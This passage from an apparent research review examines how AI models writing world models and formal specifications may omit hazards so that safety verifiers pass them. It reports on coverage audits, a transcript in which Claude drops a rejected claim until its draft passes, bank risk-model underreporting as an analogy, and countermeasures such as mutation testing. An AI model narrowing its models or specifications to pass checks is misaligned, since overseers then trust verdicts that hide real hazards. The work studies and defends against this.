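Additions like these are usually less worrying for safety than omissions, though they can exhaust the verifier or bring in an unsupported safeguard.

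The open-ended situations produced the opposite pattern in four of the five authors. Each author made 27 attempts.

| Author | Passed mechanical checks | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 17 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed every mechanical check, but Claude's coverage was more than three times as high. A developer who relied only on those checks would have had no reason to prefer one author to the other.

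A separate comparison covered 11 world models from each of these two authors. All 11 of Claude's models gave at least one player a choice of actions, and ten included chance events. Only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's models offered a choice, and only one included chance events. At least nine of its models therefore had neither, so each starting state led to a single possible future. A verifier could check that future against a specification, but it could not detect harm that would result from a different decision by the AI system or from bad luck.

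The AI-written models also left out people. Depending on the situation, they had on average 30% to 77% as many players as the researchers' criteria required.

### How far to trust the scores

Coverage is measured against references that Djaffal and colleagues wrote themselves, so a score of 0.21 does not mean that 79% of the situation was missing. Open-ended situations can have several reasonable descriptions, so the researchers derived the references for these from lists of criteria. When they tested their scoring on ten small world models that people had written, three had coverage between 0.53 and 0.69. The researchers attributed this to the models being more detailed than the reference, rather than to missing content.

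The scores also depend on how the software matches one model to another. Claude Opus 5's coverage for the games was 0.31 under a strict method that compares how states and actions connect, and 0.91 under a looser one that counts features. The finding that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's models contained no choices is more reliable, because it does not depend on comparison with a reference model.

An automated checklist for the meaning of the models showed little of the difference between the two authors. It accepted all 27 of Claude's open-ended models and 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers call these results preliminary. They had designed a review by human annotators but not yet carried it out.

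The audit of software specifications used language models as judges. Their votes on faithfulness agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Copies of one model may share blind spots, so this agreement does not establish that the votes were right. The link between the audit and the hidden tests is better evidence, since the judges never saw the test results.

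The judges could consult the reference repair and the names of the hidden tests, but the author could not, so some specifications may have failed because the author lacked information. Ma and colleagues identified issues in which nobody could have specified the tested behavior from the public text alone. In one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test expects a threshold of infinity, but the issue proposes capping thresholds at 1. There were only 11 to 37 such cases among the 500 issues, depending on the verifier. Even if Claude failed on all of them, they would account for at most 7 percentage points of a failure rate of 37% or more.

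### Omission and selection

An audit at one point in time can find omissions in individual world models or specifications, but it cannot detect selection, which is a change in how common those omissions are. In Price equation terms, the audits estimate the share of narrow models (those that leave hazards out) before any selection. Predicting that share in the next round also requires the rates at which narrow and wide models pass the safety checks.

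Claude's specifications passed the audit in all four Nagini runs for 118 issues, in none for 139, and in only some for the other 243, almost half of the total. Training with GRPO could select on variation like this if the reward depended on it.

World models also vary from one attempt to the next. Djaffal and colleagues sent each author the same request three times for each game, with the randomness setting at its minimum. The three results were structurally equivalent in only 15 of the 45 author-game pairs.

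Small changes to a prompt may add to the variation. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the prompt gave the location as India, the world model Llama 3.3 wrote let the robot get from evidence to punishment in two steps, but when the prompt gave it as "USA (Native American)", the complaint had to pass through a chain of 16 states. Each version was sampled only once, so the difference could be due to chance, but a safety verdict might well depend on it.

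Narrow and wide specifications passed the verifier at almost the same rate in the software study. Across the four runs, the verifier accepted 1,998 of 2,000 implementations under the specifications Claude wrote for them. If half of the specifications were narrow and both failures involved wide ones, one round of selection on the verifier's verdict would raise the narrow share by only 0.05 percentage points.

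That calculation covers only the final submissions. Claude called the verifier about five times per issue, and the verifier accepted 30% of those calls. Claude revised its work until something passed, and this kind of retrying filters world models even without training.

A transcript published with the study shows one such revision, for an issue in which Django failed to clear a record's identifier after deleting the record. The verifier rejected Claude's draft twice because of how a claim about the identifier's initial value was written. Claude then dropped the claim, and the draft passed. The initial value did not matter to the issue, so the change did no harm, but the verifier would have accepted the removal of an important claim just as readily. Comparing rejected and accepted drafts could show whether revision tends to narrow what they cover.

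The pass rate was also high because Claude wrote the implementation itself and could fit it to the specification. An author given a finished controller for a water plant can't adjust it this way, so if the controller is unsafe, an accurate world model will fail the safety check.

### Contracts for existing code

Authors are closer to that situation when they write specifications for existing code. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to make 303 C functions pass VeriFast, a verifier. The models had to supply whatever the proof needed and could change each function's contract (its preconditions and postconditions). The researchers gave three versions of each function's intended behavior, one in English, one as a detailed formal contract, and one as a less detailed formal contract. Of the 2,727 results,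 31.4% verified.

The researchers judged that 87% of the resulting contracts were equivalent to the intended ones, 5% were stronger, 4% were weaker and 3% had changed in some other way. Of the results that started from an English description, 114, or about one in eight, were weaker, compared with two of the 1,818 that started from a formal contract.

The AI authors thus rarely weakened a contract that someone else had written. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in the software study when it had to prove an implementation against a finished specification. It kept at least 99.9% of the supplied clauses in every run, although dropping one could have made the proof easier. Claude could usually prove the specification as it stood, so it had little to gain from changing it. An AI writing a world model has no finished original to preserve, so its situation is closer to that of the AI models that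 worked from English.

Among the three models, those that weakened fewer contracts also passed more often.

| Author | Weakened contracts | Results that verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 24.5% |

A customer who chose among these three models by pass rate would have picked the one that weakened contracts least. This is the opposite of the effect predicted in theory, but three models are a very small sample, and greater skill could explain both the higher pass rate and the fewer weakened contracts. Fan and colleagues examined a sample of failed results and traced 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of this type of verifier, such as its syntax. Selecting for passes would therefore at first mainly reward knowing the tool, much as it removes broken world models in the first round of the earlier example. Selection among a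 single model's contracts would depend on whether its weakened contracts verified more often than its others, which the totals don't show.

The classification is also rough. The researchers agreed only weakly when judging contracts (kappa = 0.38), and they attribute many of their disagreements to ambiguity in the English descriptions. Nearly all the weakening also occurred in those descriptions.

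### Why authors leave things out

Omissions could reflect limited ability, a reasonable choice of abstraction or habits from earlier training. Limited ability clearly contributes. Claude Opus 4.8's specifications passed the audit 59% of the time for issues that would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and 35% of the time for those that would take one to four hours. But Claude produced a passing specification at least once for 361 of the 500 issues, and for many of these it was able to cover the required behavior but did so only some of the time.

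Some omissions may be sound engineering. The benchmark's own reference specifications for the Django deletion issue differ in what they cover. The Velvet version describes one record and the reported number of deletions. The Lean version describes every record in a batch, and the Nagini version also limits how often the code may contact the database. All three rule out the reported bug. The judges had instructions not to demand a copy of the reference, but they still had to decide which differences mattered. In the study of world models, agreement with the reference varied more from game to game than from author to author. The researchers suspect that the games with low agreement have several reasonable descriptions.

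Earlier training is the hardest explanation to assess. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received the same descriptions of open-ended situations, but one mostly added structure while the other mostly left it out, so the prompts alone cannot explain the difference. Past rewards for passing tests might explain it, but so might a learned preference for short answers or some other difference between the models. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers would have to compare one model before and after training with that reward, as Soubki and colleagues did for sycophancy.

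The studies also lack the paired designs that could help to tell a habitual author from a pass-seeking one.

If limited ability were the main cause of omissions, they should become rarer as models improve. Claude Opus 5's high coverage fits that expectation, but GPT-5.6 Sol covered less of the open-ended situations than Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek, even though it wrote valid world models far more reliably than they did.

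## Field evidence from human modelers who need approval

People were writing models that determined their own approval long before AI systems did. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and regulators use those estimates to set how much capital the banks must hold. Economists have compared the estimates with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers and with later defaults.

### How a bank's model sets its capital requirement

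A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Shareholders bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. Banks generally prefer to hold less, partly because deposit insurance and tax rules make debt cheaper. Under international rules drawn up by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a bank must satisfy

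capital ≥ 0.08 × Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ

where *L*ᵢ is the amount of loan *i* and *w*ᵢ is its risk weight. The sum is the bank's risk-weighted assets.

The first Basel rules, from 1988, fixed the weights by category. The second set, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate weights from their own models once supervisors had approved the models. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The regulators' formula converts this probability into a weight, which rises steeply at first and then more slowly. An unsecured loan of €1 million requires about €52,000 of capital at a default probability of 0.38% and about €61,000 at 0.54%.

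The bank is therefore the model author, and it passes if its capital covers the requirement its own model produces. Unlike the verifier in guaranteed safe AI, supervisors also examine the model. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and then validate it every year. Many banks have more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

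German supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this gradual approval as a natural experiment. They had central bank records for 2008 to 2012 on loans of at least €1.5 million from the 45 German banks that adopted internal models. Some firms had borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the firm would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

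The estimates for approved portfolios were also lower than the actual default rate, averaging 1.8% when 2.6% of the loans defaulted. In the portfolios awaiting approval, the banks estimated 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The table divides the approved loans into four equal groups by the bank's estimate and gives capital as a percentage of the unsecured loan.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Actual default rate divided by estimate | Capital, using the estimate | Capital, using actual defaults |
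|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7% | 9.4% |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if actual default rates had replaced the banks' estimates. Honest errors can explain only part of the pattern in the table. Sorting loans by a noisy estimate puts many underestimates in the lowest group, but it also puts overestimates in the highest group, and the banks underestimated defaults there too.

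The banks charged more interest on loans in approved portfolios, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, and the difference persisted when comparing loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its low estimates of risk should have charged less. The economists had to infer these rates from firms' accounts for a small part of the sample, but the rates are the best evidence that somebody in the banks knew the loans were risky. That person may not have been the modeler, since the staff who price loans may know things that the risk model leaves out.

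Banks do not seem to have lowered their default estimates for existing loans after approval, a change supervisors could easily have noticed. The bias appeared in new loans. In 2010, estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers. Leaving out such information narrows the model's boundary.

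Even so, the approved models were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, so a supervisor who tested only how well a model ranked borrowers would have preferred them.

The recorded estimates could also be too low without any bank intending it. If several banks make honest estimates, the one with the lowest may offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate is recorded. The lowest of ten honest risk totals at the invented water plant passes for the same reason. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they accept that this selection may have contributed, but the higher interest rates suggest it is not the whole explanation. They also considered whether rigid rules had prevented banks from correcting their models. However, banks with more freedom to set the inputs had lower risk weights and higher losses, although the sample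 was too small for a full statistical test.

### Fifteen banks' estimates for shared loans

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own risk estimate to regulators. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the reports of 15 banks on loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos subtracted the median estimate from each bank's estimate. One bank's default estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

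Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower, its default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital were about one percentage point lower than those from banks with plenty. Even a smaller drop in the estimate, from 1.5% to 0.8%, lowers a typical loan's risk weight from 90% to 75% and cuts the required capital by a sixth. Lower estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern.

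The relationship between low capital and low estimates also held within individual banks over time. A fixed comfort with risk, which might lead some banks to hold less capital and make lower estimates, cannot explain that. Banks with little capital might also join only the loans they feel optimistic about, so Plosser and Santos looked at banks that had arranged the loans themselves and had less choice about taking part. The relationship was stronger among those banks.

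The bias was greater for loans to private companies, where regulators have less public information to compare with a bank's estimate. It was also greater for risky loans, whereas Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe ones. Both papers attribute their result to the shape of the same formula. Behn and colleagues reason that a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos reason that a risky loan needs a larger reduction to save the same amount. Because the same incentive can explain either pattern, the two findings give little support to that explanation. The papers also use different main measures, one proportional differences and the other percentage points.

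Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so their results do not show whether banks with little capital were too optimistic or the other banks were too cautious.

### Risk weights before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, covered more countries in less detail. They followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 and calculated each bank's risk-weighted assets as a share of its total assets. After supervisors approved a bank's models, this share fell by 0.029, from an average of about 0.515. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

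A fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because regulators intended internal models to lower requirements somewhat. Mariathasan and Merrouche list four possible causes: safer lending, better measurement, faulty models and manipulation. To test for safer lending, they added controls for types of loan, which left only 148 observations. The overall effect was then no longer statistically significant, but it remained so for banks with little capital.

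Mariathasan and Merrouche's evidence for manipulation is indirect. The fall in reported risk after approval was smaller in countries with strong external audits and larger where one supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those without approved models but fell at those with approved models and little capital. Banks with little capital also did not report more bad loans after approval, which Mariathasan and Merrouche take as a sign that the banks' models were not simply poor. They concede that these banks may have been slower to classify loans as bad.

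This is the weakest of the three designs, since the approvals coincided with a financial crisis that changed what banks owned. The German comparison is stronger because it holds the borrower and the year constant.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor, which limits how much a bank can save by using its own models. Its risk-weighted assets become

max(*A*ₘ, 0.725 × *A*ₛ)

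where *A*ₘ is the total from the bank's models and *A*ₛ is the total under the regulators' standard weights. If the standard total is €100 billion, a bank whose models give €60 billion must use €72.5 billion.

The floor removes the reward for reducing the total below €72.5 billion, but a bank at €90 billion can still gain by bringing its total down to that level. The floor also penalizes a bank whose loans are safe enough to justify a lower total. Such a bank has a reason to move into riskier loans with the same standard weight, which was the problem internal models were supposed to solve.

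The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the average rise in banks' risk charges at 8% by 2033. Some supervisors now want to weaken the floor. France's has pushed for permanent changes, which Finnish and Dutch supervisors oppose (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, reported in November that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements more than the other options. The French supervisor argues that inspections and repairs of banks' models have already dealt with the unwarranted variation (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). The European Central Bank's review of internal models alone took more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

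In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further in one respect, by ending the use of internal models for credit and operational risk at the largest banks, as Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* explains. Banks could still use some models for market risk, without an output floor. The plan sets no deadline for implementation, and R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described it as a proposal in July.

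Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favor simpler rules such as leverage ratios, which compare capital with total assets and need no risk model. They doubted in their earlier paper that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adjust their lending to whatever those models missed.

### Corn ethanol with and without land-use change

Most of the bank studies concern numbers inside a model, like the water plant operator's 80% catch rate. In the dispute over corn ethanol, the conclusion can depend on what the model includes.

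Ethanol's supporters argued that it was better for the climate than gasoline because growing corn absorbs the carbon dioxide that the fuel later releases. Earlier calculations covered the farm, the factory and the vehicle. *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (Searchinger et al., 2008) added emissions from land clearing. When American corn goes into fuel, food prices rise, and farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to grow more crops, which releases carbon stored in the plants and soil.

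Searchinger and colleagues estimated gasoline's emissions at 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. Without land-use change, they estimated ethanol's at 74 grams, or 20% less. Emissions from clearing land, spread over 30 years, added 104 grams and made ethanol's total 93% higher than gasoline's.

A law passed in December 2007 had made this difference decisive. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires suppliers to blend biofuels into the fuel they sell. Under the 2007 law, emissions from ethanol made in new plants must be at least 20% lower than those from gasoline in 2005. Congress exempted existing plants. It also set part of the boundary by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to count significant emissions from land-use change.

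In its 2009 proposal, the EPA estimated that ethanol from a typical new gas-fired plant would produce 16% less emissions than gasoline, counting emissions over 100 years and discounting later ones. Over 30 years without discounting, it would produce 5% more. Both estimates missed the 20% saving that the law required, but the choice of time horizon and discounting changed the result by 21 percentage points. The 2010 final rule used 30 years and estimated a saving of 21% for an efficient gas-fired plant, with a range of 7% to 32%. The EPA had meanwhile revised its assumptions about crop yields, the land that farmers would clear and the animal feed that ethanol plants produce as a by-product. Each revision had a scientific justification, and the narrow pass does not show that the agency was aiming for one.

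Later estimates of the land-use term vary widely. Hertel and colleagues (2010) estimated 27 grams in *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. California's fuel regulator used 30 grams in 2009 and about 20 from 2015. Scully and colleagues (2021) estimated about 4 in *Carbon intensity of corn ethanol in the United States*. The table adds each figure to the 74 grams that Searchinger and colleagues used for all the other terms.

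| Source of the land-use term | Land-use emissions (g/MJ) | Ethanol's total (g/MJ) | Compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 74 | −20% |
| Scully and colleagues | 4 | 78 | −15% |
| California, 2015 | 20 | 94 | +2% |
| Hertel and colleagues | 27 | 101 | +10% |
| California, 2009 | 30 | 104 | +13% |
| Searchinger and colleagues | 104 | 177 | +93% |

With the other terms held constant, only the model that leaves out land use reaches the threshold. In practice, those terms have changed too. Scully and colleagues also estimate lower emissions from farms and factories, and their total is 46% below gasoline's. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark and colleagues (2022) used data on changes in American cropland and concluded that ethanol's emissions were probably at least 24% higher than gasoline's. Taheripour and colleagues, including researchers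 at Argonne National Laboratory, disputed their methods.

In 2025 Congress excluded indirect land-use change from the emission scores used in a separate program, a tax credit for clean fuels, for fuel made after that year. The exclusion improves corn ethanol's score without changing how the corn is grown or the ethanol is made.

### Intent, selection or disagreement

The German study gives good evidence that approved models drifted toward favorable results while the banks stayed formally within the rules. The other two bank studies are consistent with this. None of the three observed how the banks chose their models. The same records could come from a bank that deliberately lowered its estimates, one that tried three defensible models and submitted the one that cost it least, or one that promoted the modelers whose results pleased its managers. Similar selection lowered standards in Smaldino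 and McElreath's simulated laboratories without any cheating.

Honest disagreement is more plausible among the ethanol modelers than among the banks, because a loan default can be observed directly and nobody can directly observe which forest a farmer cleared because of American fuel policy. But the ethanol modelers could see which assumptions would meet the threshold, unlike scientists who preregister an analysis before seeing its result.

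### What carries over to AI authors

The banks' supervisors usually examined one model at a time, which made a moderate bias hard to distinguish from bad luck. The bias became obvious when economists pooled thousands of loans. Reviewers of AI-written world models could miss a bias in the same way, and developers could avoid this by pooling each author's models. The bias was greater for private companies, which also suggests looking first at hazards on which reviewers have little independent information.

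A bank gains money from a lower capital requirement. An AI author has no shareholders, so it comes under similar pressure only if its training, or a customer's choice between authors, depends on whether its world models pass the safety check.

A world model may also lack the correction that banks get from seeing which loans default. Of roughly 51,000 approved loans in the German records for 2008, about 1,600 defaulted within a year. The invented water plant, with sensor drift included, would exceed its chlorine limit only about once in 33 years, so its own history would be of little help in checking whether the author had left drift out.

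AI authors can also make many more attempts than human modelers. A German bank had to use a model internally for three years before it could seek approval for it. In Soubki and colleagues' work on sycophancy, each short training run rewarded or rejected 12,800 answers. If safety verdicts select for narrow models, the effect could appear within one training run, before any plant has operated long enough to expose it.

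Behn and colleagues could not observe the same bank in 2007 under two sets of rules, so they had to rely on delays in the approval process. Researchers can run the same AI author more than once. Developers can copy one author, reward one copy for passing verdicts and another for accuracy, and give both the same plants to model. If the copies then omitted sensor drift at different rates, differences in their initial skills or information could not explain it. The comparison would still not show whether the copy trained on verdicts knew what it was leaving out.

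## Tests of technical checks on AI-written models

A developer who doubts a passing result can test the world model behind it. Some tests need only the text that the author submitted. Others compare that text with something the author did not write, such as a running program, a second model or data from the plant. Both kinds have found real faults, but only a comparison can reveal a hazard that the text leaves out.

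### Vacuity and mutation tests

A vacuous property, such as the postcondition "true", passes because it rules nothing out. Every property also passes vacuously if the world model's assumptions contradict each other. If the chlorine model assumes both that the sensor is new and that it is at least a year old, no starting state fits, so no run can break the limit. An engineer can test for this by running the verifier on a statement that is always false. If that statement passes, the model has no runs.

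In mutation testing, the tester makes a small change to a property and runs the verifier again. If the original property fitted the model closely, the changed one should fail. Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Prover*, give the example of a counter running from 0 to N. The property "the count is between 0 and N" passes, but changing it to "between 1 and N" makes it fail because the counter starts at 0. The property "true" also passes, but it contains no range to change.

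Spencer and colleagues built this test into the training of a 20-billion-parameter language model that turns English descriptions into TLA+ specifications. The model's position is close to that of a world-model author rewarded for passes, because it writes both the system's behavior and the property that the checker TLC tests it against. The reward depends on four tiers:

- Bronze: the parser rejects the specification.
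- Silver: the specification parses, but TLC finds a violation, cannot load it or runs out of time.
- Gold: TLC visits every reachable state, and the property holds in all of them.
- Diamond: in addition, TLC finds a violation after a random mutation of the property.

The paper's abstract defines the two lowest tiers differently, but its results follow this list. In the main training run, the model received broken specifications to repair. It earned a reward of 0.1 for raising one to Silver, another 0.3 for Gold and another 0.6 for Diamond. The researchers then tested each version on 30 new problems.

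| Version | Gold or better | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on verified examples | 4 | 4 |
| Comparison run, trained on ranked pairs of outputs | 7 | 6 |
| Final version, trained on repairs | 9 | 9 |

The final version passed both tiers on 30% of the problems, and none of its nine passes had a trivial property. In the comparison run, one of the seven passes did. Spencer and colleagues take the final version's result as strong evidence that it does not exploit TLC with trivial properties. But with only nine passes, the true rate of trivial properties could still be as high as about 28%. The table also includes no version rewarded for plain passes, so it is not evidence that the mutation test kept trivial properties out.

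The test can pass a trivial property or fail a good one. It makes one of three changes at random: negating part of the property, flipping a comparison (= to ≠, or ≤ to ≥) or swapping a named constant for another. If it negates the trivial property "the count equals itself" or flips its equals sign, the result is false everywhere, so TLC finds a violation at once and the trivial property reaches Diamond. Spencer and colleagues write that no mutation of "true" can cause a violation, but this holds only if their software never negates it. A good property can fail if the test swaps N for a larger constant, because the loosened version still holds.

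A property can also be sensitive to mutation and still be unimportant, as the researchers acknowledge. At the water plant, "the tank level stays between 0 and 50" would pass the mutation test without covering chlorine. Most of the Diamond specifications followed one template, a small system with a property requiring each variable to stay within its range. Such specifications also dominated the training examples, so the model may have learned the template from them rather than from the reward. The final version solved six of the nine problems on mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, but none of the 12 on communication, concurrency, transactions and puzzles.

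Each TLC run takes between one and 60 seconds, and the mutation test requires a second run. Spencer and colleagues say that checking limited them to about four attempts per training step on two graphics processors.

### Why mutation cannot reveal missing sensor drift

The narrow chlorine model contains only pump faults and control errors, and its total risk of 0.05% a month is within the limit of 0.10%. The plant fails, as it should, if a tester changes the limit to 0.01% or flips "at most 0.10%" to "at least 0.10%", so the narrow model does well on the mutation test. The wide model, which also includes sensor drift, has a total risk of 0.25% a month, so it fails the original property and never reaches the mutation test. If developers applied TLA-Prover's reward scale to these results, starting from a Bronze draft, the narrow model would receive 1.0 and the wide model 0.1.

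More mutations would not solve this, because the result depends only on the submitted text. Suppose two plants are identical except that one has a sensor that drifts, and the author submits the same text for both. Any test that uses only the text gives both plants the same result, although the pass is right for only one of them.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* for language models that translate English problems into formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. A wrong translation, such as one with "<" in place of ">", may get the same verdict as the right one. Any score based on the verdict alone then rates the two equally. On such pairs, the score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random right translation above a random wrong one, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

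A checker that Singh and colleagues trained to read both the English problem and the translation did much better. Its AUROC was 0.961 on 950 translations, 260 of which were wrong but gave the right verdict. The checker was trained on examples that Z3 had compared with a reference translation, but it needed no reference when in use. Like the judge in *FormaRL*, a similar checker would probably detect missing drift only if the plant's description mentioned it, or if the checker's general training had covered drift in chlorine sensors. In the second case, the checker would be relying on information from outside the submission.

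The tester could also mutate the world model instead of the property. If the model contains the equation "reading = concentration", changing it to "reading ≠ concentration" introduces a sensor error, and the plant may then fail the check. A reviewer would learn that the verdict depends on a perfect sensor, but not whether the real sensor is perfect. In an ordinary mutation test, the failure would count as a good result because it shows that the property is not vacuous. If the model's controller uses the concentration directly, with no separate reading, there is no equation to change.

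### Wrong outputs and reference specifications

When a program already exists, developers can compare its specification with what the program does. *SpecRL*, which gives zero reward to trivial annotations, also measures how much the other specifications rule out. The researchers run a program on several inputs, and for each input a language model generates wrong outputs that a good specification should reject.

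One example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 it returns 5, and three tests replace that with the wrong outputs 3, 14 and 100. A weak specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. It rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. A fourth test uses an empty list and replaces the program's output of −1 with 99. The weak specification accepts this too, because it doesn't cover empty lists. The tests can therefore expose an input range that is too narrow as well as a guarantee that is too weak.

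An annotated program scores 0.2 if it compiles, another 0.3 if it verifies, and up to 0.5 more depending on the share of wrong outputs its specification rejects.

The researchers tested the method on 232 programs from a different source than the training data. Training raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts that passed verification from about 5.4% to 10.4%, and the share of wrong outputs that its specifications rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%.

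Yan and colleagues compare each new specification with a reference. Let *P* and *Q* be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and *P*′ and *Q*′ the new ones. The model earns an extra reward if the verifier can prove both

*P* ⇒ *P*′ and *P* ⇒ (*Q*′ ⇒ *Q*)

To pass the comparison with the reference, a new specification must accept every input that the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the output. Without a reward for passing this comparison, the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference kept falling during training, because the model left out clauses it could not prove. Adding the reward stopped the decline and only slightly reduced verification success.

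Claude wrote these references, so they can have gaps, and an author gains nothing by improving on them. *SpecRL* gives the example of a function that searches a list for a name. The reference specifies what must be true if the function reports a match, but not if it reports none, and it rejects two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained to match or beat references wrote a specification that rejects five, and a model trained with *SpecRL*'s reward wrote one that rejects all eight.

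At the water plant, checking a submitted model against a reference that allows muddy water would reveal if the model allows only clear water. If the model and the reference both leave out sensor drift, the check would miss the omission.

Rewarding an author for ruling out behaviors could even do harm when it writes world models. In *SpecRL*, the verifier checks that the specification accepts everything the program does, and the tests check that it accepts little else. When the researchers removed verification from the reward for a smaller model, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of the specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. Some probably rejected correct outputs too. A physical plant has no source code for a verifier to compare with the model. If testers mistakenly listed a drifting sensor's readings as impossible,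 the reward would favor a model that treats the sensor as perfect.

Generating 58,256 tests for *SpecRL* cost about $250, and the four main training runs took about 3,160 GPU-hours. Scoring took almost half of the training time, and the verifier took more of that time than the tests did. The difficulty of building tests was a larger practical limit. The researchers could build them for only 4,663 of the 15,906 verified programs in their main source, often because a program's structure did not suit their software.

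### Known bugs and real code

Ma and colleagues needed 500 reliable reference specifications for SWE-Proof, their benchmark of real software issues. AI agents wrote them with access to the correct repair, the faulty code and the project's hidden tests. Each specification then had to pass a series of checks.

The corrected code must pass verification, and the original faulty code must fail. The researchers also made small changes to the corrected code and required most of the changed versions to fail. This test changes the system and keeps the property fixed, the reverse of what TLA-Prover does.

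Other checks cover the assumptions about functions that the repair calls but does not change. Software runs the real function on random and hand-picked inputs and rejects the assumption if even one result violates it. The assumption must also be strong enough for the proof to work. A separate check compares the formal version of the repair with the repository's code on at least 100,000 inputs.

Finally, some language-model auditors look for correct behavior that the specification would reject, and others try to build a faulty program that satisfies it. The auditors also write sets of correct and faulty programs, which the verifier has to classify correctly.

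The known-bug check would be useful at the water plant if engineers had a record of a controller that overdosed the water after its sensor drifted. They could run that controller in the submitted world model and see whether it fails. If the model leaves out drift, the controller might well pass, which would contradict the record and show that something is missing from the model.

Testing assumptions against reality is harder at a plant than in software. A computer can quickly run a Python function 100,000 times, but a sensor drifts over months, so 100,000 readings taken while it is new would all support the assumption that it is accurate. Software tests can also miss rare cases. If one random input in a million violates an assumption, 100,000 random tests have a 90% chance of finding no violation.

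The auditors at a new plant would also have no correct answer to consult, whereas in SWE-Proof, real code and a known repair can show whether a suspicious behavior is right.

The specifications cannot express some behavior, even when the repair is known. On a second benchmark, the method produced specifications that passed every check under all three verifiers for 242 of 266 issues. For 22 of the others, the repair changed nothing that preconditions and postconditions can describe. Most of those repairs only moved or renamed code, but some altered side effects. Ma and colleagues also say that no formal guarantee can connect a specification with what people meant by an informal request.

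### Whether callers meet an assumption

An author can make a failure disappear by adding an assumption that excludes it. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in software, using the example of a function that reads four bytes from memory. An AI agent first assumes only that the memory address is not empty, and the model checker finds a case in which fewer than four bytes are available. The agent then proposes assuming that four bytes are always available.

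The assumption is harmless if every part of the program that calls the function checks the length first. Otherwise it hides a bug. The model checker cannot distinguish the two cases, because its query does not include the callers. The researchers' system, BMC-Agent, therefore uses a separate solver query to test whether a known caller could violate the new assumption, and rejects the assumption if one could.

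Researchers ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by AI. In 611 rounds of refinement, the system rejected 95 proposed assumptions. It is unclear how many of those would have hidden a real bug. The system reported 43 possible bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21. They estimate a cost of about $0.15 and an average run time of 85 seconds per function.

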